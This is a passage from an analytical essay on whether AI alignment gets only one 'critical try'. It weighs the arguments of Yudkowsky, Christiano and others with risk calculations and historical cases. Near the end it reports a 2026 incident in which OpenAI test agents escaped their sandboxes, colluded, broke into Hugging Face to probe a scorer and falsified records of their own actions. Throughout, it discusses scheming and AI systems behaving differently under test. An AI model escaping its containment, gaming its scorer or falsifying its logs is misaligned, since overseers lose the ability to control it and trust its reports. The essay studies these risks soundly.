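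These calculations assume the same odds of survival on every attempt. With AI, the odds probably depend on how capable the system is. People can expect to survive mistakes with weak systems but may not survive the same mistakes with strong ones. In that case, a series of fairly safe tests would be followed by an attempt that was not safe at all.

### One attempt after ten tests

Suppose, then, that every failure of the decisive attempt is terminal, but that people can run ten safe tests before they make it. Without the tests, the attempt would fail with probability 0.5. If each test lets people cut the remaining probability by 20 per cent, the probability of ruin is

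0.5 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

If the tests are so unlike the decisive attempt that each one cuts the probability by only 2 per cent, it is

0.5 × 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.41

In both cases, people run the same number of tests and get exactly one decisive attempt. The difference comes from transfer, the degree to which lessons from the tests hold in the decisive attempt. With transfer as poor as in the second calculation, people would need about 110 tests to reduce the risk as much as ten tests with good transfer would.

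A five per cent chance of losing everything is still frightening. An engineer might launch an uncrewed rocket with the same chance of exploding, because the company could build another. Getting the risk down to one per cent, which Bostrom would still have taken very seriously, would take 18 tests at 20 per cent each, so even good transfer might not be enough if people were in a hurry. The 2002 principle gives people a reason to demand a much lower probability of failure on the decisive attempt than they would accept if they could try again, although it does not make failure more likely.

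The calculation also assumes, optimistically, that tests can reveal every kind of fault. Suppose instead that 0.2 of the original 0.5 risk comes from faults that appear only in systems strong enough to take over. Ten good tests would reduce the other 0.3 to about 0.03, leaving a total risk of about 0.23. More tests could not reduce it below 0.2. People would have to deal with the remaining faults another way, perhaps through a better theory of how such systems work, or by not making the attempt.

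The figures 0.05, 0.23 and 0.41 do not cover the full range, because the starting probability of 0.5 is also invented. Someone who thought alignment was easy or nearly impossible would choose a very different one. The first-try claim is true in all of these cases, so the claim alone is not enough to establish how dangerous the attempt is.

### More than one decisive attempt

People could get the "first critical try" right and still be in danger, though the phrase can make it sound otherwise. Carlsmith warns that they might go on to build an even more powerful system that could also take over. A reader of *Irretrievability* expects several such attempts in quick succession if AI systems start designing their successors. An AI might learn to make the next system smarter before learning to make it safe, and the method that aligned one generation might fail on the next.

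The risks add up. If people make ten decisive attempts, each with a 5 per cent chance of failing, the probability that at least one fails is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

That is about as bad as a single attempt after ten poor tests. But if the first attempt carries a 5 per cent risk and each success teaches people enough to halve the risk of the next, the total risk stays below 10 per cent however many attempts they make. People could therefore be fairly safe in the long run without ever reducing the risk of an attempt to zero, as long as it kept falling fast enough.

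Sam Marks, whom other readers had accused of misunderstanding Yudkowsky, described a similar view in the same discussion. He thinks there is some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of AI capability, and that people can reduce it substantially by using less capable systems to prepare, for instance by doing alignment research or strengthening the world's defences. In his view, this repeats a limited number of times, until either a catastrophe happens or people hand over to AI systems that can handle the rest properly.

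Marks accepts that there will be critical tries. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about how far preparation can reduce the danger of each one, and says *Irretrievability* did not change his mind about that. His position would make little sense if the first-try claim already implied that preparation was useless.

### Does the principle prove too much?

If the 2002 principle were enough to establish the first-try claim, it would establish a similar claim about every existential risk. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, covers causes as different as asteroid impacts, wars and physics accidents, and finds that extinction would require events that have been very improbable in the past or have never happened. The principle applies to all these causes, but it would be strange to conclude that people will get exactly one attempt at preventing each.

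Asteroids are the clearest counterexample. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's 2026 post, the reader who called an asteroid a deadline also proposed defining a critical try as an attempt that is itself likely to prevent further attempts. Launching a superintelligence would qualify because it could stop anyone from launching another, but sending a rocket to deflect an asteroid would not, because a miss would not itself prevent another launch.

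The number of launches then depends on how much warning there is. Suppose building a mission, sending it and measuring the result takes three years, and each mission has an even chance of failing. With ten years' warning, people could send three missions one after another, and the chance that all three failed would be 12.5 per cent, or less if they learned from the failures. With four years' warning, they would have time for only one mission, and the chance of failure would be 50 per cent. With two years' warning, they would not have time for any. The 2002 principle applies equally in all three cases.

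Another difference between asteroids and AI makes the AI case look better in one respect. An asteroid arrives whether or not anybody launches a rocket, so people have to try something even if they expect to fail. A superintelligence is dangerous only if somebody builds it, so people who were not ready could delay the decisive attempt and run more tests, as long as nobody else went ahead.

People can also learn how dangerous an asteroid is without being hit by one. According to an article on Big Think, the estimated risk of an extinction-level impact was about one in 200 million a year before the Spaceguard survey began looking for large asteroids, and fell to less than one in 15 billion once astronomers had tracked most of them. Boslough (2016) thinks two decades of searching would have revealed any asteroid 10 kilometres across on course for Earth, but warns that smaller ones that could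 kill billions of people and bring down civilization remain undiscovered.

The survey, which cost a few hundred million dollars, is a good example of the proactive approach that Bostrom asked for. But astronomers did not have to get it right the first time. If they missed an asteroid one year, they could find it the next, and they could improve their telescopes and methods between attempts. Acting in advance is therefore a different requirement from succeeding on the first try, and the 2002 principle supports only acting in advance.

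Some attempts allow no second try if they fail but are still hardly worth worrying about. Carlsmith imagines scientists running a new, small-scale experiment near a supervolcano. If the experiment set off an eruption that killed everyone, nobody would learn from the mistake. But everything people know about volcanoes suggests that it wouldn't cause an eruption. He makes the same point about drinking from a bottle of water, which is a critical try for the drinker if the water might contain a deadly poison.

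The volcano experiment does not involve AI, but it would otherwise count as a decisive attempt by any reasonable standard. It is safe because scientists already know enough about eruptions to be confident that a small experiment will not cause one, and they learned this without causing the eruption they want to avoid. Before using an AI system that could take over the world, people would need similarly good evidence that it would not. They would have a strong reason to look for that evidence because they could not try again, but that does not establish whether weaker systems can provide it.

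## Do survivable AI failures teach enough? The two sides

Paul Christiano, Sam Marks and Joe Carlsmith accept that people may face a decisive attempt at alignment. They disagree with Yudkowsky, or are at least less certain than he is, about how well lessons from weaker systems will transfer to that attempt.

### The case for learning in advance

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) writes that solving a scientific problem without learning from experiments and failures would be "incredibly hard," but he does not expect alignment to require this. He thinks researchers will get plenty of feedback about what works and can use much the same methods as in other research and development. He doesn't claim this makes the problem easy. He notes that scientists usually choose problems just within reach, but people chose alignment because it is important, and nobody has made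 sure that it can be solved.

Christiano objects that stories about AI takeover often feature a machine far more intelligent than it would need to be. In his view, the decisive attempt involves the first system that could take over, and by then people will have worked with systems only slightly weaker. If that first dangerous system is vastly superhuman, people must already have used all weaker systems safely, and some of those could help them. The last safe system and the first dangerous one may therefore be fairly similar, which bears directly on whether lessons from one transfer to the other.

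In a comment on Christiano's post, Marks wrote that AI systems may begin to deceive people before they are good at it. Researchers who caught a clumsy attempt could study how training produced the deception, change the training, and try again.

The odds favour the researchers if a weak system keeps trying. Suppose they have only a 30 per cent chance of catching each attempt, and the system makes ten. If the attempts are independent, the probability that they catch at least one is

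1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

But a system that waits until it is strong makes no early attempts for anyone to catch. Marks's argument therefore works best if some AI systems are impatient or overconfident while they are still weak.

Marks also thought companies would have commercial reasons to solve some alignment problems early, because nobody can sell an AI to run a power grid if it keeps doing unsafe things. He hoped that studying how AI systems change as they become more capable would give researchers some confidence that a method tested on today's systems will work on later ones.

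Carlsmith, who cited the Moon landing as a success that people had prepared for in safer conditions, adds that people might catch an AI trying to take over and learn from that. He also considers the possibility that AI systems will never "scheme", or pretend to be aligned in order to gain power later, because training may not produce that kind of motive. People would then be safe without a cure for scheming, but they would still need good evidence that AI systems were not scheming before staking everyone's lives on it.

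Carlsmith thinks it is particularly important whether AI systems will actively work against people's attempts to learn about their motives, but he does not try to settle this in his essay.

Another argument for optimism is that lessons from weak AI systems may not need to apply directly to superintelligence. One reader of *Irretrievability* expects most of the hope to come from handing safety research over to AI systems. The lessons would then have to hold only for AIs competent and honest enough to continue the research, and those AIs could deal with superintelligence. This does seem easier than getting from present systems to superintelligence in one step. But another reader replied that it is much harder to ensure that each AI builds a successor that cares about people than to build the first AI that does.

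### Why a safe test may be the wrong test

Yudkowsky published *Irretrievability* on 4 May 2026, partly out of frustration with people who thought he was against experiments. He accepts that earlier systems teach people something. The French learned from the First World War, and NASA learned from its earlier probes. But he denies that people will learn enough from weaker AI to survive superintelligence.

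His main argument starts from the fact that researchers who want to survive their experiments can run only experiments that will not kill everyone if they fail. They therefore have to develop their theory of how to survive a dangerous AI by studying AI that is not dangerous, or not yet. An AI that is too weak to take over, and reasons well, will also know that it is too weak. Its behaviour may reveal little about what it would do if it expected to win. In Yudkowsky's words, "The distribution is inherently different not least because it is safe." ("Distribution" here means the range of conditions in which people observe the system.)

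He compares this to deciding whether to trust somebody with a billion dollars. Lending the person ten dollars first does not help much, because even a thief would have good reason to repay it. He also imagines a Greek city whose philosophers choose a future dictator by watching how virtuously a boy behaves. The boy knows that adults are watching and can punish him, and his mind will change as he grows up. The comparison seems fair, because people who have power over others often behave differently from people who want it. But it is incomplete, because nobody can inspect the boy's brain, copy him a thousand times, or put each copy in a different situation.

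Yudkowsky had given a more detailed version of the argument in his 2022 list of reasons for pessimism. He argued that some alignment problems may not arise in weak systems, and that others may return after researchers appear to have fixed them. He gives deception as an example of a problem that appears in fairly capable systems. People who know nothing else about when such problems appear, he says, might guess that about half of them come after deception. Researchers would then face those problems when they could no longer trust a system's apparent good behaviour.

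Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky grants that this would help, but only if they correctly predict all the dangerous problems, create each one in a weaker system, and find solutions that still work in the stronger one, which he thinks sounds hard. But he offers the halfway point only as a guess. If deception came near the end of the sequence, researchers would have had evidence undistorted by deception about most of the other problems.

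A member of the AI Futures Project, a group that runs tabletop exercises about advanced AI, explained in the comments why testing AI may be harder than testing other machines. Engineers can test a space capsule with a dummy because the capsule responds to the dummy's weight and cannot detect that there is no astronaut. An AI may be able to tell whether it is running a company's research or being tested. This would be like capsule software with a "test" setting that engineers had to switch on for every test and off for every real flight, and that affected much of the rest of the program in ways nobody could read.

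An AI could also behave differently without intending to deceive anyone. Thousands of copies doing research together would encounter far more new ideas and arguments than any test had included, and these might change what the copies want. The same commenter compares this to testing a car for one day in a workshop and then driving it for ten years through Texas dust and Canadian snow. Each new AI may also differ from the last in many ways at once, because companies often combine several improvements that they have tested only briefly.

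Yudkowsky thinks engineers succeed at difficult projects largely because they choose projects they already understand. An aerospace engineer begins with a design that, according to well-established physics, should work if nothing surprising happens, and then spends years looking for surprises. No amount of testing and caution would be enough for the same engineer to make a contagious virus that stopped people from ageing, because nobody has a good theory of what such a virus would look like. Yudkowsky considers AI companies closer to medieval alchemists, who knew many recipes that worked but did not know why, so they could not predict which new recipes would work.

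This is probably Yudkowsky's best reply to the example of the Moon landing. NASA knew the relevant physics before it sent anyone, and its tests mainly had to find faults in a plan that was sound in principle. If he is right that nobody has such a plan for superintelligence, tests would have to supply much of the theory as well. Christiano can answer that experiments often do supply theory, and that researchers can start testing before the theory is complete.

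### What the three failures are meant to show

Yudkowsky cites the failures of Viking 1, Mars Observer and the Maginot Line as evidence that serious people can prepare carefully and still learn too little, and he draws a different lesson from each.

Engineers could not physically reach the Viking 1 lander on Mars to repair it, and a faulty update cut off their only way of sending another. They tried to guess where the antenna was pointing, but never regained contact. Yudkowsky compares the ability to send updates to an aeroplane's wings, which hold it up but do not make it weightless. He thinks people who plan to correct a superintelligence after switching it on likewise remain in danger from anything that damages their means of correcting it.

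One reader objected that the fault came from a mistake made on Earth, not from conditions on Mars, and that more careful people could have caught it before sending the update. Another asked why engineers had not found it by testing the update on a replica. These points weaken Viking 1 as an example of poor transfer, because a safe test might have taught the engineers what they needed to know. The lander had also worked on Mars for about six years before the update, which makes it a good example of preparation succeeding on a task that nobody could practise in full.

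The loss of the Mars Observer probe illustrates the problem of novelty. The mission cost $813 million, and NASA had almost eight years between approving it and launching it. According to Yudkowsky, its engineers had experience from earlier probes, tests in space-like conditions, exact knowledge of the relevant physics, a good understanding of how the parts behaved, and extensive, careful thought about what could go wrong. They still lost the probe, probably to a slow build-up of vapours in zero gravity that a vacuum chamber on Earth could not reproduce.

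This is the strongest of the three examples, because the engineers' tests seem to have missed a condition that existed only in the real attempt. Yudkowsky argues that AI will be worse. People understand the inside of AI systems far less well than NASA understood space, and he thinks going from a weak AI to a superintelligence is a much bigger change than going from a test chamber to space. NASA's advantages were not enough, so he concludes that AI companies, which lack them, will fail too.

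But a single lost probe can show only that such preparation sometimes fails. Finding out how often would require counting the probes that arrived as well. A former aerospace engineer gave figures in the comments for cubesats, very small satellites that universities and companies often build from standard parts. Until about 2009, around half never made contact after launch or lost it within days, but the proportion later dropped to about 20 per cent. He attributes most of the improvement to serious companies launching many copies of the same satellite, and to universities buying parts that had already flown.

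So repeated launches taught people a lot, but mostly about equipment they reused. The former engineer thinks that beginners who build their own satellites without such help still fail well over half the time. Whether AI developers are more like the people who reused equipment or the beginners depends on how much of each system they carry over to the next.

Yudkowsky uses the Maginot Line to argue that a large failure can be ruinous even when many smaller ones are survivable. France could lose a soldier or a fort and carry on, but it could not survive losing the campaign. The invasion was gradual, with German battalions crossing the border one after another, but the French had no time to rebuild their defences between them. The lessons French generals had drawn from the previous war also made them confident in beliefs that turned out to be wrong.

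Readers disputed the history of the Maginot Line. One cited the military historian Bret Devereaux, who says France built it to force any German attack through the Low Countries, where the French army could meet it. If so, the fortifications largely worked as intended, and the French made their mistakes elsewhere. Another reader replied that the German advance through the Ardennes was still enough to lose France the war, and that French war games had revealed this danger, but the high command dismissed it.

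That reply preserves Yudkowsky's point that France had only one chance, but it makes the example less useful as evidence about transfer. The war games were a safe and apparently good test, and the generals failed because they ignored the result. A reader who knew the Soviet nuclear industry made a similar point about Chernobyl, another of Yudkowsky's examples. At least two people had calculated, in classified reports, how the reactor could explode under the conditions in which it later did. The authorities thought the technical fix was too expensive and told operators to avoid those conditions, but the control room did not display the figure they needed to do so.

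These cases support a different kind of pessimism. People may fail the decisive attempt because safe tests could not have warned them, or because they were warned and did not act. Better experiments would help with the first problem but might do very little about the second.

### How much is enough?

Several readers of the post pointed out that historical disasters can illustrate how preparation falls short, but not how far the lessons from one AI system will apply to the next.

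Marks, one of these readers, said that the post had left out the part of Yudkowsky's view he most wanted explained. He thinks Yudkowsky often describes how work on weaker systems could turn out to be useless but seldom discusses the most plausible reasons to expect it to be useful. Marks thinks this work matters enough that leaving it out of a forecast of AI catastrophe makes the forecast substantially worse. He says that how much the work helps depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use that time, and how similar those systems are to the stronger ones.

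Yudkowsky's defenders answered that critics keep replying to a claim he did not make. One pointed out that NASA's job would not get easier if it stopped running experiments, so the fact that a launch allows no second try shows only that experiments may not be enough, not that they are unimportant. Another said that Yudkowsky had spent about two decades looking into how hard alignment is and had given his reasons elsewhere, and that this post was meant to explain a single idea.

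This is a reasonable defence of the post, but it means readers must look elsewhere for an argument that transfer will be poor. One reader who mostly sided with Yudkowsky admitted to having no decisive answer to Christiano's reasons for thinking people will find ways around the difficulties.

Another objection was that both sides in a war get only one attempt. Germany also had one chance to make its plan work, and the plan succeeded. Having a single attempt therefore does not make failure likely, and two evenly matched sides each have about an even chance. One reader asked whether this should reassure people about AI, since an AI that tried to take over would also be doing so for the first time.

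Yudkowsky's own definition allows for this. A reader suggested that he had distinguished AI from asteroids because evidence gathered before the decisive attempt would come from conditions too different for it to be worth much. Yudkowsky replied that war differs from ordinary policing in what happens after a failure, not in how fast war changes. A city can try again after its police fail, but a conquered country cannot. His answer keeps the number of attempts separate from the chance of success, as the objection requires.

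The comparison with war may still make humanity's chances look better than they are. The reader who raised the point about Germany doubted that one failed AI takeover would lead people to prevent all later ones. If it did not, people would have to defeat every later attempt, because a single success would be enough for AI systems to win. Humanity's chances would then depend largely on whether people learned more from each failed takeover than the next AI did, since that AI could presumably read about the earlier attempts too.

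The commenter from the AI Futures Project was one of the few who put numbers on any of this. If people had to get one decisive attempt right, and were only as overoptimistic as people usually are about their projects, he would give them about a two-thirds chance of success. But he expects several such attempts. With just two independent ones, the probability of at least one failure would be

1 − (2/3)² ≈ 0.56

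He thinks secrecy, poor understanding of AI and competition between companies make the odds even worse. He puts the chance of failure at 80 or 90 per cent if companies continue with their current plans, though he admits he has no good way to calculate this. His overall estimate of disaster is lower because governments might agree on rules that slow the race.

Competition worries him most because it leaves people less time to see problems and react. For the same reason, driving across a city at an average of 80 miles an hour is much more than twice as hard as driving across it at 30. In several of his group's role-playing exercises, the AI systems told their company that they could not reliably align the next generation and needed more time. The chief executive overruled them because a competitor might get ahead. A role-playing game is weak evidence about what a real executive would do, but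 it illustrates how people could have a useful lesson and not use it.

A reader of Carlsmith's essay made the same distinction. Even if people *can* learn enough from safer situations, they may still fail to do so. Christiano's case is mainly about what people can learn, and he could be right about that even if Yudkowsky was right about what will happen.

### Could preventing small failures make things worse?

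Everyone in this debate assumes that preventing AI accidents is good. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne present an argument in *AI Safety* that it may not be. They describe the argument as a puzzle, in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a conclusion that is very hard to believe.

"AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?" describes a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The kind thing to do is to refuse, because the chalk would not prevent her fall but would let her climb high enough for it to kill her instead of breaking a few bones.

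The argument about AI has the same structure. Its premises are:

1. A serious safety failure will happen at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse things are expected to go.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the time of its first failure.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

Conclusion: people should not introduce the safety measures.

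Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They do not object to precautions such as sterilizing surgical instruments or locking the front door, because these do not help anyone create a greater danger. They argue that AI is different because when a system seems safe, people can keep making it more powerful.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that failure is certain. An optimist can reply that safety may improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this because safety measures depend on fallible people and equipment, and because safety gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, while a powerful machine can do great damage almost at random. Even if AI helped people improve safety as fast as the danger grew, they say, chance would sometimes put danger ahead, and the later this happened, the worse the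 disaster would be. These are reasons to expect failures, but they do not establish that a terminal failure is inevitable, and nobody who believed that alignment could succeed would accept that claim.

Another objection is that people can learn from failure. The total harm matters more than the harm done by the first failure, and an early failure might teach people how to avoid later ones. Oddly, Cappelen and colleagues discuss learning mainly as an argument *for* safety measures, because a later and more serious first failure would teach people more, as a broken ankle might teach a climber more than a bruise. They reply that if safety measures make one climb worse, they will make every later climb worse for the same reason. But this assumes that nothing carries over from one climb to the next, which someone who believes in learning from failure would deny. Cappelen and colleagues admit that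 they have no decisive argument against a very optimistic version of the view, in which the more serious fall persuades everyone to give up climbing for good.

Suppose an early AI failure would kill 10,000 people and a later one would kill a million. Preventing the early failure saves 10,000 lives, but it increases expected deaths overall if it raises the probability of the later failure by more than one percentage point. If the later failure would kill all eight billion people alive, an increase of about one in 800,000 would be enough.

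Nobody can estimate such small changes in the chance of the later disaster, or even be sure of their direction, so the tiny threshold is little reason to let the early failure happen. The early failure might frighten people into being careful. It might equally lead them to fix one obvious fault and carry on with more confidence, in which case 10,000 people would have died and the later disaster would be no less likely.

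The argument also leaves out failures that harm nobody. If researchers can produce a failure on purpose in a laboratory, as biologists tried to do by making a dangerous organism out of recombinant DNA, they can learn from it while still doing everything possible to prevent it outside. This again raises Yudkowsky's question of whether a laboratory failure is similar enough to the one they fear.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, suggest a more political use for accidents. If humanity's best hope is to ban more powerful AI, people should be ready to use any accident to build support for a ban. If the best hope is to detect and disable dangerous systems reliably, they should try very hard to prevent accidents. People could learn from an accident that they should stop building more powerful AI, even if they learned nothing about how to make it safe. That lesson would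 depend much less on whether what people learn from survivable failures also applies to more dangerous systems.

### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement is about how many important differences there will be between the last safe test and the decisive attempt, and how many it would take to cause a disaster. One reader of *Irretrievability* thought people on Yudkowsky's side expect a single important difference to be enough. More optimistic people think either that it would take several or that each possible difference is less likely to matter.

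The closest thing to a direct test would be to check how well lessons carry over from one generation of AI to the next. Before training a new system, researchers could write down which failures they expect and which existing remedies should work. If they were usually right over several generations, including some with substantially new designs, Yudkowsky's side should become more hopeful. If unexpected kinds of failure kept appearing, or old ones kept returning after researchers thought they had fixed them, Christiano and Marks should become more worried. One reader, drawing on forecasting research, said it would be important evidence if safety staff at the leading companies thought they could learn a great deal from one model to the next.

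The two sides also disagree about whether deception will be detectable early. Marks's hope would gain support if researchers regularly caught clumsy attempts, changed the training, and could confirm that the system had stopped deceiving them rather than become better at it. It would lose support if they discovered, perhaps by accident, that a capable system had been deceiving them for a long time, or if systems behaved well mainly when they recognized a test.

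Confirming this would be much easier if researchers could read an AI's motives from its internal workings instead of relying on how it chooses to behave. One reader of *Irretrievability* places much of their remaining hope in this kind of research, since it could reveal a dangerous failure while people still had time to stop it. Another replied that a company that discovered such a failure would carry on anyway, for fear that a rival would catch up. Answering that objection would require seeing companies stop when they found something alarming and not resume until they understood it, even at a serious commercial cost.

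A series of good results, however long, would not include the decisive attempt. In an older discussion about whether researchers could treat alignment as an ordinary machine-learning problem, Yudkowsky wrote that he was mainly nervous about whether anyone could test the disagreement before it mattered most. If the important problems appear only in systems strong enough to take over, both sides should expect the same encouraging results until such systems exist. Somebody who expects this will want a theory of why the results should continue to hold, and Christiano's side will have to say how many good results would be enough without one.

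## Evidence on learning without a fatal mistake

Outside AI, the first atomic bomb test, in New Mexico in July 1945, is about as close as anyone has come to a decisive attempt. Bostrom called it the first existential risk that humans had made. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, could not learn from a smaller explosion whether it would ignite the atmosphere, so they had to calculate the answer.

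### Would the air burn?

The worry was mainly about nitrogen, which makes up most of the air. At very high temperatures, nitrogen nuclei can collide hard enough to react and release energy. If this energy heated the surrounding air until more nuclei reacted, the reaction might spread around the world.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the case against this at Los Alamos in August 1946. The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it. Very hot air loses energy mainly because its electrons give off radiation. Air is transparent to this radiation, so most of it escapes without heating anything nearby. The physicists therefore compared two rates:

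safety factor = energy lost to radiation ÷ energy gained from nuclear reactions

If the factor is above 1, the reaction dies out.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react at such temperatures, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed, for instance, that the nuclei would react about as often as their size allowed. The factor still never fell below about 1.6, and it fell that low only at a temperature that no bomb then under consideration could produce in enough air. Heating enough air to that temperature would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres. Even with such a bomb, the escaping radiation would collide with electrons and carry away still more energy.

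"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" did not claim to rule out every danger. The air might conceivably burn in some less simple way that the report had not analysed, and a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might still contaminate the atmosphere badly enough to cause a worldwide catastrophe. The report recommended further work because its argument was complicated and rested on too few experiments.

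All this was a year after the test. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, physicists knew before the test that the atmosphere could not catch fire. Teller was a little less definite. In October 1945 he wrote that the risk had been greater at the first test than with a hydrogen bomb, because in July the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts.

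Later calculations supported them. In 1979, scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory found that igniting the oceans would take about twenty times their actual amount of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and a bomb of 20 million megatons to set them off.

The ignition calculation is good evidence that people can get a dangerous first attempt right without a disaster to learn from. The harmless outcome is weaker evidence because, on Bostrom's view of selection effects, survivors were bound to find one in their past. But the physicists had an easier task than AI developers. They had to find out whether air would burn, and because it could not, they didn't have to design a bomb that would avoid burning it. They also understood the relevant forces well, and air does not behave differently when it is being tested, as an AI system might. AI researchers have no comparable ratio they could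 calculate to find out whether a system would try to take over.

### Castle Bravo

In 1946, the physicist Percy Bridgman objected to a plan to explode an atomic bomb under water. He feared that the water might start to fuse, and argued that even the best minds lack the imagination to foresee what may happen under unfamiliar conditions. He was wrong about the water, but the experience of the Los Alamos scientists in 1954 gave his general point some support.

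On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, its designers predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, and the bomb produced 15. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* puts the prediction at 5 to 6 megatons. The explosion was therefore two to three times as powerful as its designers expected.

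The designers had underestimated how much the fuel, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium, would add to the explosion. About 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6, and most of the rest was lithium-7. According to The National Interest's *America's Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon*, neutrons from the explosion turned lithium-7 into helium and tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses very energetically. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

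The designers had left out an important process, and Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could not rule out the same kind of mistake in their own work. An error by a factor of two to three would have exceeded their smallest safety factor, 1.6. The comparison is rough, because they had deliberately exaggerated the danger and the margin was much wider at temperatures that real bombs could reach. Still, it suggests that the ignition calculation was convincing because of its pessimistic assumptions as well as the skill of the physicists.

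Castle Bravo supports Yudkowsky's view that capable people can prepare carefully and still miss something that only the real attempt reveals. But humanity survived this mistake and learned from it. For example, the test showed that the new solid fuel worked very well, which made hydrogen bombs easier to deploy. The public outcry also contributed to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The treaty came nine years after Castle Bravo, and governments continued testing underground.

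A bomb can only burn the fuel it contains, which limits the damage from underestimating it. But an AI system two or three times as capable as its makers expected might be able to stop them from correcting the mistake.

### Two false alarms

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a simulated attack had got into the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars that would have detected real missiles, found nothing, and called off the alarm within minutes. NORAD then built a separate testing facility so that its staff would no longer have to run tests on the live warning computers.

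In June 1980, the displays showed incoming missiles again, on two days in the same week. This time a faulty computer chip had put false numbers into the warning messages. Engineers replaced the chip and added checks to catch corrupted messages.

Each repair dealt with the fault that had just occurred, and the first repair could not have prevented the second fault. Being able to compare the computers with independent sensors protected people on both occasions, even though nobody had predicted either fault. The United States continued to keep missiles ready to launch within minutes of a warning. This made false alarms so dangerous because a president would have had very little time to find out whether a warning was real.

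This is fairly good evidence for Wildavsky's idea of resilience, since a general safeguard did more than a prediction could have done. It is less reassuring about superintelligence, because a misaligned AI system, unlike a faulty chip, might interfere with whatever people used to check its behaviour.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The best-documented AI failure of 2026 began as a safety test in which OpenAI measured how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. It ran the models as agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, inside isolated computing environments called sandboxes. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got out in July and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

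Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, investigated independently. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had intended to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

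OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. The agents soon found a way to work out the expected answers without solving the tasks, but wrongly assumed that an automated scorer would check their method. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the effort did not raise their scores.

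Some agents recognized that they were going beyond their instructions. One held back because it judged that it should not harm real infrastructure, then continued when another agent told it to. Others refused to take part. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that contact with other agents had taken the models outside their usual training conditions. This resembles the worry, raised in the comments on *Irretrievability*, that many copies working together would encounter influences that no test had included.

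The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7 per cent of the records they evaluated. Marks had hoped that researchers would catch AI systems deceiving people while the systems were still bad at it, and this case partly supports that hope. But the agents were trying to fool the scorer, and investigators found the falsifications only after the attack. A system with a long-term plan to deceive people might have been more careful.

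The investigation had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 extremely long records to examine, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. They did not examine OpenAI's planned repairs, so their findings are not evidence that the repairs will work.

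### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs" in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Agents began leaving messages for one another in May, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. A team at the company noticed around that time. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a test in which agents were communicating improperly, but those on call advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

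In early July, the agents overloaded a shared service, and it stopped working. OpenAI then repaired the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found a different way out and started communicating again. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July.

The conditions for trial and error were mostly in place. Everyone had survived the earlier failures, some people had observed them, and the next case was very similar. The breach began 46 days after the unauthorized access of 26 May. But the people who had seen the first signs were not in charge of responding, and according to OpenAI, its leaders did not grasp what the messages meant. As at Chernobyl, part of the problem was that a warning did not lead to enough action.

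The models were also learning during those weeks. OpenAI trains them partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results and makes it more likely to repeat whatever produced them. In some cases, the training rewarded agents for probing systems that were off limits. OpenAI later found that this behaviour had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the breach. When a failure goes undetected, developers therefore miss the chance to learn from it and may also train the AI system to repeat it.

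### What OpenAI changed

After the breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for the latest models it intended to release and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards. It isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and its other systems. It also required automated monitoring of the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. This monitoring now covers all reinforcement learning and testing in which its more capable models use tools.

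Perhaps the most important change is that OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In June, staff let the run continue.

OpenAI also changed its training in response to a pattern in the failures. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22 per cent), but those tasks made up 93 per cent of the ones that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI is therefore training models to recognize a broken task, ask for clarification or stop. Probably nobody would have worked out a lesson this specific without seeing the failure.

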